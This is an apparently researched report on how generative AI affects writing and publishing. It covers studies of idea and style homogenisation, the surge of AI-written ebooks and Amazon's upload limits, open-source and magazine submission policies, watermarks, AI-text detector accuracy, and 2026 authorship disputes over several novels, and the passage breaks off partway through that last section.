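A similarity score doesn't show what has gone missing. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, wording the request 64 ways and repeating each wording 50 times. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which developers had tuned further.

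After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and they mentioned social and political approaches or alternative economic systems less often. When asked about poverty and homelessness, models favoured universal basic income and retraining, and rarely mentioned reforming landlordship or pensions.

The paper describes renewable energy as about 44.7 times more likely to appear in large post-trained models than in base ones, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If a base model mentions renewables in 20% of its answers, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of 11.2, or 92% of answers, which is 4.6 times as many.

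The prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, usually in one sentence, so a model that keeps naming the same one may be following the instruction. The models also didn't all narrow in the same direction. Nuclear energy became rarer after post-training in the open models, but four fast models from major developers mentioned it often. An editor planning a series on climate policy should still list the kinds of solution the series has to cover before anyone uses a model, because a writer is unlikely to notice that a topic is absent if it never comes up.

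### Evidence from published writing

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and speeches, and found that writing styles are becoming more similar while the overall meaning stays the same, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Their study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, following a 2025 preprint titled *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*.

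They also had three models rewrite thousands of human texts, which reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning, but a score that high can't rule out a serious change to an author's argument, such as a missing "not". Software was also six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics from the rewrites, which matters to anyone who uses writing samples in recruitment or mental healthcare.

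The three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) are now old. The rewriting figures also show what happens when a model rewrites a whole text, which is more than many writers let it do.

Other studies have found little or no convergence. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024. Words typical of language models had become more common, but vocabulary had not become less varied. Two of the three measures of variety barely changed, and the third rose.

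This is good evidence that news writing hasn't become poorer in vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether articles have become more alike. A hundred articles could all use the same rich vocabulary. The result is therefore compatible with Juzek's finding that words that models overuse have spread through news writing in most of the languages he examined.

After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no abrupt shift towards uniformity in either political camp on Reddit following ChatGPT's release, and no convergence on the technical question-and-answer sites. The Reddit evidence is somewhat mixed, because similarity in all the groups did drift upwards compared with the trend of 2021 and 2022. Many people also still write their own forum comments, so these results are weak evidence about novels or marketing copy.

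### Where a person should work

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of remedies in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*. They divided short-story writing into planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision, and passed each story from one contributor to the next. Some chains consisted entirely of people, some entirely of GPT-4 Turbo, and others used people for only one job. They measured variety as 1 minus a story's average similarity to other stories from the same prompt and set-up.

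Across drafts and revisions, variety averaged 0.53 for the all-human chains and 0.19 for the all-AI ones, although judges rated the AI stories more creative (5.10 versus 4.35 out of 7). Two AI chains with the same prompt produced stories in which a researcher treats a conscious machine as compensation for losing his daughter.

| People's job in an otherwise automated chain | Human contributions per story | Variety of the final stories |
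|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 |
| Writing | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 |

Human review produced no detectable gain in variety over the all-AI chains. Reviewers could only comment, and the model rarely incorporated their suggestions. This is a problem for any publisher whose writers now review machine drafts, because their comments may improve each text without making the collection more varied.

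Having a person plan the story preserves more variety than having a person write it. When revising in the all-AI chains, the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated, so it tends to keep a person's premise once it has one. People more often removed or transformed parts of the story. Stories that people wrote from an AI plan started out nearly as varied as stories that AI wrote from a human plan, but they lost more of their variety in later AI revisions.

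Li and colleagues recommend planning over revising because stories that people revised received lower creativity ratings. But with about 24 chains per set-up, neither that drop nor the difference in variety between planning and revising was statistically significant. A stronger reason to prefer planning is that it needs one human contribution per story instead of two.

All four mixed set-ups also remained much less varied than the all-human chains. The model is old, and the stories were only a few hundred words long.

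### Several models, different prompts and rewards for originality

Using more than one model might help preserve variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared the key ideas across short essays that people wrote alone, with one assistant, or with Claude and ChatGPT together in different roles. For creative essays, for example, one model commented on imagination and the other on structure.

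| Help | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

The two-assistant group's work was as varied as that of the group without AI. But its advantage over the one-assistant group could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the experiment changed both the number of assistants and their roles, so it can't show which change helped. People with two assistants also more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

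Each writer in the one-assistant group was randomly given either Claude or ChatGPT, and the group's ideas still converged. Telling half the staff to use a different company's model may therefore not be enough to keep their ideas varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) instead proposes varying the personas a model adopts.

The evidence on prompts is mixed. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. They then had GPT-5 score the results and measured the spread of the scores.

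| Change in the spread of scores (variance) | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the essay holds together | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

A detailed instruction made the essays more varied in depth of argument, but they still became uniform in coherence. Two essays can get the same score for completely different arguments, or different scores for the same argument, so a wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of ideas. No students used AI in this study, so it shows how prompts affect a model's rewriting but not how people respond to it.

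Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of models' answers. But Inoshita and colleagues cite a study by Moon and colleagues in which human-written college admissions essays added more new ideas than GPT-4's, even after the researchers changed the model's prompts and settings. Peter and colleagues told models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering. The answers became somewhat more varied, but alternative economic systems hardly ever appeared and clean transport became rarer. ClimateGPT, a specialised model, stayed closer to the base models' variety, though it also neglected some topics.

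Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which changes how a model picks its next word, and found that most of the similarity remained. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one method can't establish that, particularly when the method doesn't seem to increase diversity at all.

Rewards for originality are largely untested here. Doshi and Hauser offered none because earlier studies of paying for creativity had produced mixed results. A prize for the best story could reduce variety further by encouraging writers to use AI ideas, which raised ratings. The reward would have to depend on what a story adds to the others. For example, an editor who has chosen 11 stories for an anthology might prefer a candidate rated 7.9 to one rated 8.2 if the latter repeats a premise already used in four of the 11. Setting a minimum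 rating first would avoid rewarding stories that are merely odd.

Based on this evidence, a publisher should ask writers for a premise of two or three sentences before they use a model. An editor can compare 40 premises in under an hour and ask some writers to change theirs while that is still easy. People's own premises can also overlap, so the comparison is useful even if nobody uses AI. When the drafts come in, the editor should label the premises again, this time from the drafts, to check that the variety has survived.

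### Whether readers lose anything

Researchers disagree about how much this convergence matters. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models standardise reasoning as well as language, which threatens the differences between people that make groups good at solving problems. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about knowledge and innovation. If everyone gets the same good answer, fewer people will explore alternatives that may be better.

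The opposing view is that models mostly standardise form, and that this is often an improvement. The rewriting results in *Nature Human Behaviour* support this view, since style converged much more than meaning, and so do some of the essay results. When GPT-5-mini improved the students' essays, the least coherent third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the most coherent third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Much of the lost variety was therefore in how clear the essays were, and few readers would miss that variety.

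Both sides can be right about different uses of AI. A model that rewrites a finished text mainly affects its form, whereas one that supplies the premise or the list of options affects what the text is about. Variety also matters more for some kinds of work than others. Readers benefit when weather reports or instruction manuals all look the same, but they want different ideas from a short-story magazine or a series on housing policy.

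The experiments don't measure the harm to readers directly. In Doshi and Hauser's study, people rated stories one at a time and enjoyed the AI-assisted ones more, but someone who reads 12 such stories in a row might enjoy the later ones less. Most studies have also tested only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

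A magazine could run a better test itself. It would prepare two issues whose stories, rated individually, score equally high. The stories in one would come from premises that writers devised alone, and those in the other from premises that a model suggested. The magazine would send each issue to a random half of its subscribers and ask them a week later which stories they remember, how many they finished, and whether they want the next issue.

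## Managing submissions when machine output exceeds reviewers' time

When writing a story or fixing a bug took days, the effort limited how much people submitted. AI has largely removed that limit, and editors can't check or compare submissions they don't have time to open.

### Why people send work that will probably fail

For someone who cares only about the money, submitting is worthwhile when

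**chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > cost of producing the work + any fee**

Suppose a magazine pays $500 for a story. An author who spends ten hours writing one, and values each hour at $20, needs a better than 40% chance of acceptance to come out ahead. If a model produces the story for $2, anything above 0.4% is enough. Someone whose model-written stories each have a 1% chance gains $3 on average per submission, while the magazine spends $20 on an editor who takes 30 minutes to read it at $40 an hour. The magazine therefore pays about $2,000 in reading time for each story it accepts from this person.

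Software maintainers face the same problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers take on when a submitter hasn't explained or tested machine-written code, or won't maintain it. Even a correct change can create this debt, because the reviewer still has to work out why the project needs it.

### The flood of new books

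Books are the best-documented case. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search results to count new English-language ebooks. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books grew about ninefold and self-help books about fivefold. According to FlowingData, Amazon told the New York Times that its internal figures show less growth, but would not share them.

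Reimers and Waldfogel also ran an AI-text detector, Pangram, on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. As a rough check against the release counts, if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, a tripling of releases would make two-thirds of new books AI books.

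Most of these books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel projected that, six years after release, AI books would have about 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. Most of that gap exists because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. Between AI and non-AI books by the same author, the gap was just over a third as large.

To estimate what readers gain, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. The estimate has changed a great deal between versions of their work:

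| Version | Comparison | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| First version, January 2026 | Book production with and without AI, in the long run | 25% to 50% |
| NBER's summary, May 2026 | Releases of 2023–25 against those of 2020–22 | about 5%, or 10% at the peak release rate |
| Revision of May 2026 | All 2025 releases against only those without detected AI | 7.23% |

NBER, the economics research bureau that circulates the paper, published *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). The paper's latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes the gain in its abstract only as modest. That description fits the May revision much better than the first version, so the figure of 25% to 50% is out of date. Even the 7.23% gain could be anywhere from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap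 one book for another.

Some gain was also guaranteed, because in this kind of model any additional book raises consumer surplus, even if a bad book raises it only a tiny amount, as Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge in the first version. The calculation leaves out the time readers spend sorting through search results and the harm from a book that misleads them. The Week's *When bots write books* mentions a machine-written biography of the journalist Kashmir Hill that was full of errors. Its supposed author published nine other books in the same week.

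### Whether other authors lose

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied the effect on other authors. They ran the full texts of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction through Pangram and matched each book to its daily Amazon sales. The table covers each book's pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
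|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with over 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as the average book with none. But these books' share of all sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and a few did very well. Eight titles under one author name earned $1.7 million before Amazon's commission.

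Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books with any sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half, which looks like strong evidence that the new books left less money for each author.

However, the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the number of books in it would have grown even if the market hadn't changed. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn $220,000. The number of selling books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, although no author is worse off. Some of the gap that Chakrabarty and colleagues found must have arisen this way.

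Their comparison of launch periods avoids the problem because it gives every book the same time on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book without detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres. Poorly selling AI books can't explain the drop by themselves, since this comparison leaves them out. In the eighth genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, AI spread latest and least, and revenue per book rose by 35%.

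This is better evidence of harm, but it isn't conclusive. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, and a genre can grow because it is in fashion. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations. They also found that books without AI text held fewer of the top 25 places in genres with more AI books. With only 25 places, that would probably happen even if no human-written book lost a sale.

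Reimers and Waldfogel reach a more reassuring conclusion. In the eight subcategories where they tracked every release, they found that authors already active before ChatGPT published more after 2023. The latest version of their paper adds that these authors' output without AI stayed stable. Both teams could be right, because an author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each.

On readership, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average human-written book attracted about as many ratings as before, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower revenue. The results may differ partly because Reimers and Waldfogel covered all 30 Amazon categories, while Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published fiction and excluded books with almost no sales. Falling prices may also explain some of the difference.

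Both results also depend on the AI detector Pangram (the next section covers detectors' accuracy). A book's preview may not include AI text that appears in later chapters. More importantly, each AI book that the detector misses counts as human-written. If more poorly selling AI books escaped detection in 2025 than in 2023, average revenue for "human" books would fall without any harm to human authors. Missed AI books could also make human authors' output look stable when it was falling.

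Other creative markets may respond differently. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee found that illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv cut their uploads more if they drew characters that AI users had taken up more heavily. The evidence on books supports a narrower worry, that some established authors probably earn less per book, even though they haven't stopped publishing.

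### Limits on publishing platforms

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, has tightened its limit on new titles at least three times since 2023:

| In force from | Limit on new titles | Most titles in a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3 a day | 1,095 |
| 2025 | 10 a week | 520 |
| 21 September 2026 | 2 a week in each format | 104 |

Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon lowered an existing limit in 2023 "to help protect against abuse", though the company said it had not yet seen a spike in publishing. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports the latest cut. An author can still release two books in a week as ebooks, paperbacks and hardbacks, and the rule doesn't affect books already on sale. Amazon says the cut is meant "to help maintain a positive publishing experience for all authors", but Holloway thinks the real reason is obviously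 the growth in AI-generated titles.

The 2025 limit would have allowed the ten books that appeared in one week under the name of Hill's biographer. Under the new limit, they would take five weeks to publish. But a cap of 104 titles a year doesn't affect most heavy users of AI. The most prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data published dozens of books a year, well below the cap. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a writer who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names. The cap would have allowed about half of them.

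The new limit is too recent for its effect to have been measured. Monthly releases roughly doubled between 2023 and late 2025 despite the earlier limits, though they might have grown faster without them. Holloway points out that the new limit will frustrate an author who wants to upload a large backlist. Amazon KDP invites people who expect to create many titles regularly to ask for an exception, but this helps only those who know about it.

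Amazon also requires publishers to tell it about AI-generated text, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards" (quoted in Reimers and Waldfogel). Publishers don't have to report AI-assisted work, and Amazon doesn't show the disclosures to shoppers. The rule hasn't changed since September 2023, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), which compares archived copies of the page with the current one. A rule like this may help Amazon manage its catalogue, but it doesn't save readers any time.

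Holloway reports that Kobo, a rival ebook seller, refuses 45% of the titles people try to upload, and that Michael Tamblyn of Kobo defends this partly because it gives his staff more time for human authors. The refusal rate doesn't show how many human-written books Kobo refused by mistake. To find out, Kobo would have to closely examine a random sample of the refused titles.

### Rules in open-source projects

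Hora and Robbes searched the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub and found written AI policies in only 118, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required disclosure of AI use.

Some projects turn work away before anyone reads it. Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust, and occasionally stops accepting outside work for a while. He argues that a project with a growing backlog has to limit what comes in.

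A project can also remove the reward for submitting. Some projects offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Closing the bounty lowers the value of acceptance in the earlier inequality, so sending dozens of doubtful reports is no longer worthwhile. But it also removes the reward for a skilled researcher who would have found a serious flaw.

There is little evidence on whether such rules work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted an AI policy had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. The policies may not be the cause, because well-run projects may be more likely both to write policies and to review carefully. These results also don't show how many hours the maintainers saved.

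Newcomers already seem to be doing worse. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. For example, projects that would have merged 50 out of 100 such contributions merged about 41. Worse submissions could explain the drop, but so could maintainers becoming more suspicious of strangers.

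Journals face a similar choice about which kinds of article to accept. A model can produce an opinion piece or a literature review from published text alone, whereas an honest report of an experiment needs new data. A journal could therefore stop taking unsolicited reviews, or take them only from authors who first send a one-page proposal. Requiring a proposal is fairer, because a junior researcher who has no laboratory but has read the literature carefully can still submit a review, and an editor can read the proposal in a few minutes.

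### What each rule costs honest newcomers

Any rule that reduces submissions will also turn away some good ones, and people without a reputation are likely to lose the most.

| Rule | Cost to an honest newcomer | How a bulk submitter can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | Very little, unless they have a backlog of finished work | Open more accounts |
| Fee | Money, before they have earned any | Pay it, if enough submissions succeed |
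| Refundable deposit | Money tied up, and lost if the editor misjudges them | Polish the work just enough to get the refund |
| Trusted-contributor list | Complete exclusion, unless the project offers a way in | Build a record with trivial changes |
| Proof of work done | Time spent on notes, tests or answers | Have a model write the proof |
| Ban on AI | False accusations, and no help with a second language | Deny using it |

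A fee works well against someone who sends hundreds of submissions. If the magazine charges $10, a person with a 1% chance per story goes from gaining an average of $3 per story to losing $7. But a newcomer with a 5% chance of earning $500 expects $25, so the fee takes 40% of their expected earnings, compared with 5% for an established author with a 40% chance. The magazine could waive the fee for everyone's first submission each year, as long as it can tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

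A refundable deposit seems gentler than a submission fee, but someone has to decide who gets the money back. If that decision takes as long as a review, the deposit saves time only by discouraging submissions.

Trusted-contributor lists save the most reviewing time, but the damage they do may take years to appear. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues on popular GitHub projects, in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made only 1.7% of the commits (recorded changes). A maintainer who shuts them out will hardly notice the missing code. But regular contributors and reviewers start out as newcomers, so a closed project will eventually have fewer reviewers.

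Rahman and colleagues' survey of reviewers suggests a better test than reputation. The reviewers wanted a limited change with a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They didn't object to AI-written work as such. They judged newcomers more by how they took part in the current review than by their profile alone. A first-time contributor can meet these conditions, so a project could ask for them in its submission form and close requests that leave them out.

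This kind of proof is useful only if reviewers can check it quickly. A screenshot of a bug before and after the fix takes a minute to look at, while a ten-page explanation gives the reviewer more machine-written text to read.

### A queue that grows by 40 submissions a week

Suppose a small magazine receives 100 submissions a week and each takes 30 minutes to judge, for a total of 50 hours. Its editors have 30 hours, so each week they read 60 submissions and leave 40 unread. After ten weeks the backlog is 400 and a new submission waits almost seven weeks. After a year the backlog is 2,080 and the wait is about 35 weeks.

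The editors could find another 20 hours a week or cut the reading time to 18 minutes per submission. They could also screen every submission for five minutes. That would take more than eight hours and leave time for 43 full readings, so they would have to reject the other 57 submissions after screening alone. Rejecting them this quickly may be reasonable if most are obviously careless, but a model can easily make careless work look polished.

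It helps to find out who is sending the work. Suppose 30 submissions come from 30 known writers, 20 from 20 newcomers, and 50 from five people who send ten each. If the editors pick 60 at random, about 30 of their readings go to the five bulk senders, and about eight of the newcomers go unread. If the editors read only the known writers, they have 15 hours to spare, but all 20 newcomers go unread.

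A limit of two submissions per person brings the total down to 60, which seems to match the editors' time exactly. In practice it isn't enough, because some weeks bring more work than others and the editors can't save unused hours from a quiet week. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where both arrivals and reading times vary at random, the average number of submissions waiting or under review is

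arrivals per week / (capacity per week − arrivals per week)

With 59 arrivals and a capacity of 60, the queue averages 59 submissions. With 60 arrivals, it has no stable length and tends to keep growing. A limit of one submission per person reduces arrivals to 55 and the average queue to 11, so most writers would hear back within days. The newcomers lose nothing, since they each sent only one.

A softer alternative to banning extra submissions is for editors to read everyone's first submission of the week before anyone's second. After four weeks, they close whatever they haven't reached and tell the writers that nobody read it. Writers can then send the work elsewhere without thinking their story was judged and rejected.

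Bulk senders can defeat both versions by opening ten accounts each. The magazine could email each new account a question about its story before an editor opens it. If a person needs ten minutes to answer, worth about $3.33, the sender with a 1% chance now spends $5.33 to gain an average of $5 and no longer has a reason to submit. A newcomer who cares about the story will probably answer. A sender who lets a model reply avoids most of that cost, so the editors should occasionally phone a few new contributors to talk about their work.

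## Establishing and disclosing how a work was made

An editor who phones a new contributor wants to know whether a person wrote the story, which is a separate question from whether it is good or accurate. Rosenbaum disclosed that he had used AI on *The Future of Truth*, but 26 of its quotations were still bad. An AI detector's score for the book, whether 0% or 100%, would not have identified any of them.

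A lot of delegated work only needs to be sound. Someone following an instruction manual needs the steps to be right and has little reason to care who wrote them. Authorship matters when a contract, a law or a reader's expectations depend on it.

The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, advice from an American writers' organisation, explains that book contracts usually require authors to promise the publisher an original text. "Original" has the same meaning as in copyright law, which in the United States requires a human author. If a book contains more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text and the author hasn't told the publisher, the publisher may be able to end the contract. A wholly machine-made plot may also break the promise. This matters commercially because publishers might be unable to stop a rival from reprinting passages that nobody can copyright.

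Readers may also care how a book was made, even when it is accurate and enjoyable. A memoir loses much of its point if nobody remembered the events it describes.

### What authors can say and show

The author's own statement is the easiest evidence to get. It can also cover uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a model for plot ideas. But authors can lie, and vague questions invite misleading answers. "Did you use AI?" could refer to a spell-checker or to a whole chapter. Bernoff's *How to avoid AI disasters like “Shy Girl”* suggests a checklist that names each use separately, such as brainstorming, writing headings and generating text for publication. Authors would also mark any passage that came substantially from a model, and only generated text would count against them.

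The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark, launched in January 2025, is a public version of such a statement. The author registers a book, signs a licensing agreement and can then put the logo on the cover. Authors may use AI for spell-checking and research, but the wording has to come from a person, according to ABC News' *Authors Guild sets up 'Human Author' portal*. The mark relies on the author's honesty, and Hindustan Times reports that some people in publishing consider this too weak a safeguard. A stricter French certificate, from the self-publishing platform Librinova, combines a contractual promise with automated analysis, an interview with an auditor and a reading of extracts, according to Gary (2026), in *Livres sans IA*.

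Records of how a work was made can support or undermine what its author says. In May 2026, readers accused Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, of using AI for his story "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won a regional round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The detector Pangram scored the story as 100% machine-written. The organisers asked authors for drafts, notes and time-stamped files. CzechCrunch's *Hon na čarodějnice v knižním světě* reports that Nazir, who said he had written six or seven versions, satisfied the judges and won the overall prize.

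Gary reports that the Quebec publisher Boréal ended its collaboration with the novelist Thélyson Orélien in October, and dropped his second book, after having his working files examined. Boréal found traces of tags associated with AI in some of the metadata. It couldn't tell how much AI had contributed, but decided that the files no longer matched his assurances. Orélien denies having a machine write the novel.

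A tag in a file is weak evidence on its own, because it could come from a grammar check or from pasted research notes. Drafts aren't conclusive either, since someone could ask a model for clumsy early versions, or type its text out by hand to produce a convincing keystroke log. The best records are hard to invent later, such as dated emails in which an editor and author argue about a scene they eventually cut. Honest authors may have few of these if they write on paper or save over the same file. Publishers should therefore tell authors which records to keep when the contract is signed, because an author can't go back and save drafts after an accusation.

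### What a watermark can show

Some AI companies now leave evidence of AI use in the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally suitable next words and normally picks among them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would produce.

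Suppose, to simplify, that a text contains 100 places where two words would do equally well. A person would pick the word the key selects about 50 times, usually between 40 and 60. A text straight from the model would match all 100 times. If a person then replaced half of those words with their own, there would be about 75 matches, still far too many for chance. If the model had only proofread a person's text and chosen five of the words, there would be 52 or 53 matches, too close to chance for anyone to detect the model's involvement.

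A short passage contains too few word choices to test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European code on marking AI content sets the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

A watermark can't settle most disputes about authorship. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and Claude's translation of a human-written book carries the mark throughout. A missing mark proves little, because the text may have come from another company's model or an older model, or may have been thoroughly rewritten. As of August 2026, Anthropic had not released a tool for publishers to check for the mark.

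### How accurate detectors are

AI-text detectors don't need a key because they look for statistical patterns that are common in machine writing, such as predictable words and uniform sentence rhythm. According to The Week, GPTZero claims its detector is 99% accurate, and Pangram claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

A detector's "99% accurate" rating doesn't mean much unless one knows what share of the texts were machine-written. If only 1% of manuscripts were, a program that labelled every manuscript human-written would be 99% accurate and detect nothing.

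The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* describes an independent test of five detectors in 2026. The Guild gave each ten articles it had published in 2022 or earlier, so the correct score was always 0%.

| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% |

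The test is good evidence against the worst two detectors. ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66%, and Sidekicker.ai scored two of the articles at 100%. But ten articles are too few to confirm the makers' claims about the best detectors. A detector that wrongly flagged 26% of human-written texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 human-written texts without a wrong flag. The articles were also short pieces of non-fiction from one organisation, and a detector may do worse on a novel.

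The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* also points out that the test contained no machine-written text. A detector set to avoid false accusations may miss a lot of such text. The one that Visokay and colleagues used on web pages, for example, missed over a quarter of fully machine-written English text.

Edited and mixed texts are harder to judge. Dibia notes in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. The Week reports that Originality.ai rated Antonio Bricio's science-fiction manuscript as certainly machine-written, then as 100% human after he deleted a few sentences. This case is a good reason not to rely on one scan, though it doesn't establish an error rate. It also shows that a low score on the Guild's articles doesn't guarantee a reliable score on fiction.

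A publisher that wants to use a detector should test it on the kind of book it publishes. It could take 100 manuscripts from before 2022 and have a model make three more versions of each: one proofread, one with every second chapter rewritten, and one written from a summary. The publisher would report the results separately for each version, because an average would hide the difference if the detector caught whole machine-written books but missed mixed ones. It would also have to decide beforehand whether the detector should flag a proofread manuscript.

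### Why a flag can be wrong half the time

As with an AI reviewer's warnings, most of an accurate detector's flags will be wrong if machine-written manuscripts are rare enough. If π is the share of manuscripts that are machine-written, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 manuscripts and a detector that catches 95% of the machine-written ones.

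| Machine-written manuscripts | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

A flag from the same detector is therefore much more likely to be right for unsolicited submissions, where machine writing may be common, than for manuscripts from authors the publisher has worked with for years. If Pangram's claimed rate holds for novels, nearly every flag is right even when few manuscripts are machine-written, as the last row shows.

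Running an AI detector on a book in pieces creates more chances for error. If an editor runs a detector with a 1% false positive rate on each of a novel's 30 chapters and treats any flag as proof, about 26% of human-written novels will fail, assuming the errors are independent.

A detector's percentage score is also easy to misread. The Authors Guild says it is unclear what these scores measure. A score of 78% might estimate how much of the text is machine-written, but it doesn't mean there is a 78% chance the author cheated. Authors can't easily dispute a score either. According to The Decoder, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, describes the company's detector as essentially a black box that can't give detailed reasons for a flag.

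Asking flagged authors for records helps, but some honest authors will still fail to produce them. The second row has 95 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. If 90% of honest authors can produce convincing drafts, and 20% of those who submitted machine-written books can fake them, about 10 honest authors and 76 others will have nothing convincing to show. The publisher would be right about 88% of the people still under suspicion.

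### The disputes over three novels

Three publishing disputes in 2026 show how differently people act on this kind of evidence.

| | *Shy Girl* by Mia Ballard | *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* by Jerry Falade | *Daggermouth* by H.M. Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspicion | Readers' complaints and a Pangram score of 78% | An editor's doubts about the manuscript | A Pangram score of 60% |
| Author's reply | Denies using AI, and says someone who edited the book did | Denies using AI to write it, and says he used it only for research | Denies using AI |
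| Decision | Hachette cancelled the US edition and stopped UK sales | His agents withdrew the book | Simon & Schuster published it |

Ballard first self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel. In May 2025, a reader on Reddit wondered whether it was "entirely AI written", according to Dorn (2026) in *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI*. Wildfire, a Hachette imprint, still bought the book directly from Ballard and released it in Britain that November. Critics later pointed to its repetitive style. Dorn says "sharp" appears over 180 times, though a person can overuse a word too.

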